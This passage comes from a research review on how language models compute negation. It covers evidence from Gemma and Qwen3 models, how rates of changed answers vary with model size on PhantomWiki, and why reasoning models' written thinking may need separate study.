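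### Larger models and models that reason first

Gemma 2 27B is the largest model in which any of these studies altered a negation feature or direction. Yoon and colleagues traced the mechanism only in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. *How Language Models Compute Negation* adds evidence from Qwen3 that negation reduces attention to the subject of a question. That part of the mechanism therefore isn't confined to Gemma, but the evidence doesn't show whether much larger models work the same way.

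Larger models don't handle negation better in every task. On average, the larger of the three Gemma 3 models change their answers more often, but on PhantomWiki the 4B model did so in 66.4 percent of cases, the 12B model in 50.4 percent and the 27B model in 70.1 percent.

None of these studies examined the internals of a model that reasons at length before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, and Yoon and colleagues analysed the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Kim and colleagues measured a lower repetition rate in a model trained to reason for longer, but this is behavioural evidence.

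Written reasoning could change how a model handles negation, as well as how often it succeeds. A model might first write that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so it needs another city. A copy-suppressing head could then attend to "Madrid" in the model's own text, even though the question never named it. The model could also check a proposed answer against what it has already written. A negation direction measured at the end of the prompt would not capture either step, so researchers would need to measure and steer during the reasoning and again just before the final answer.
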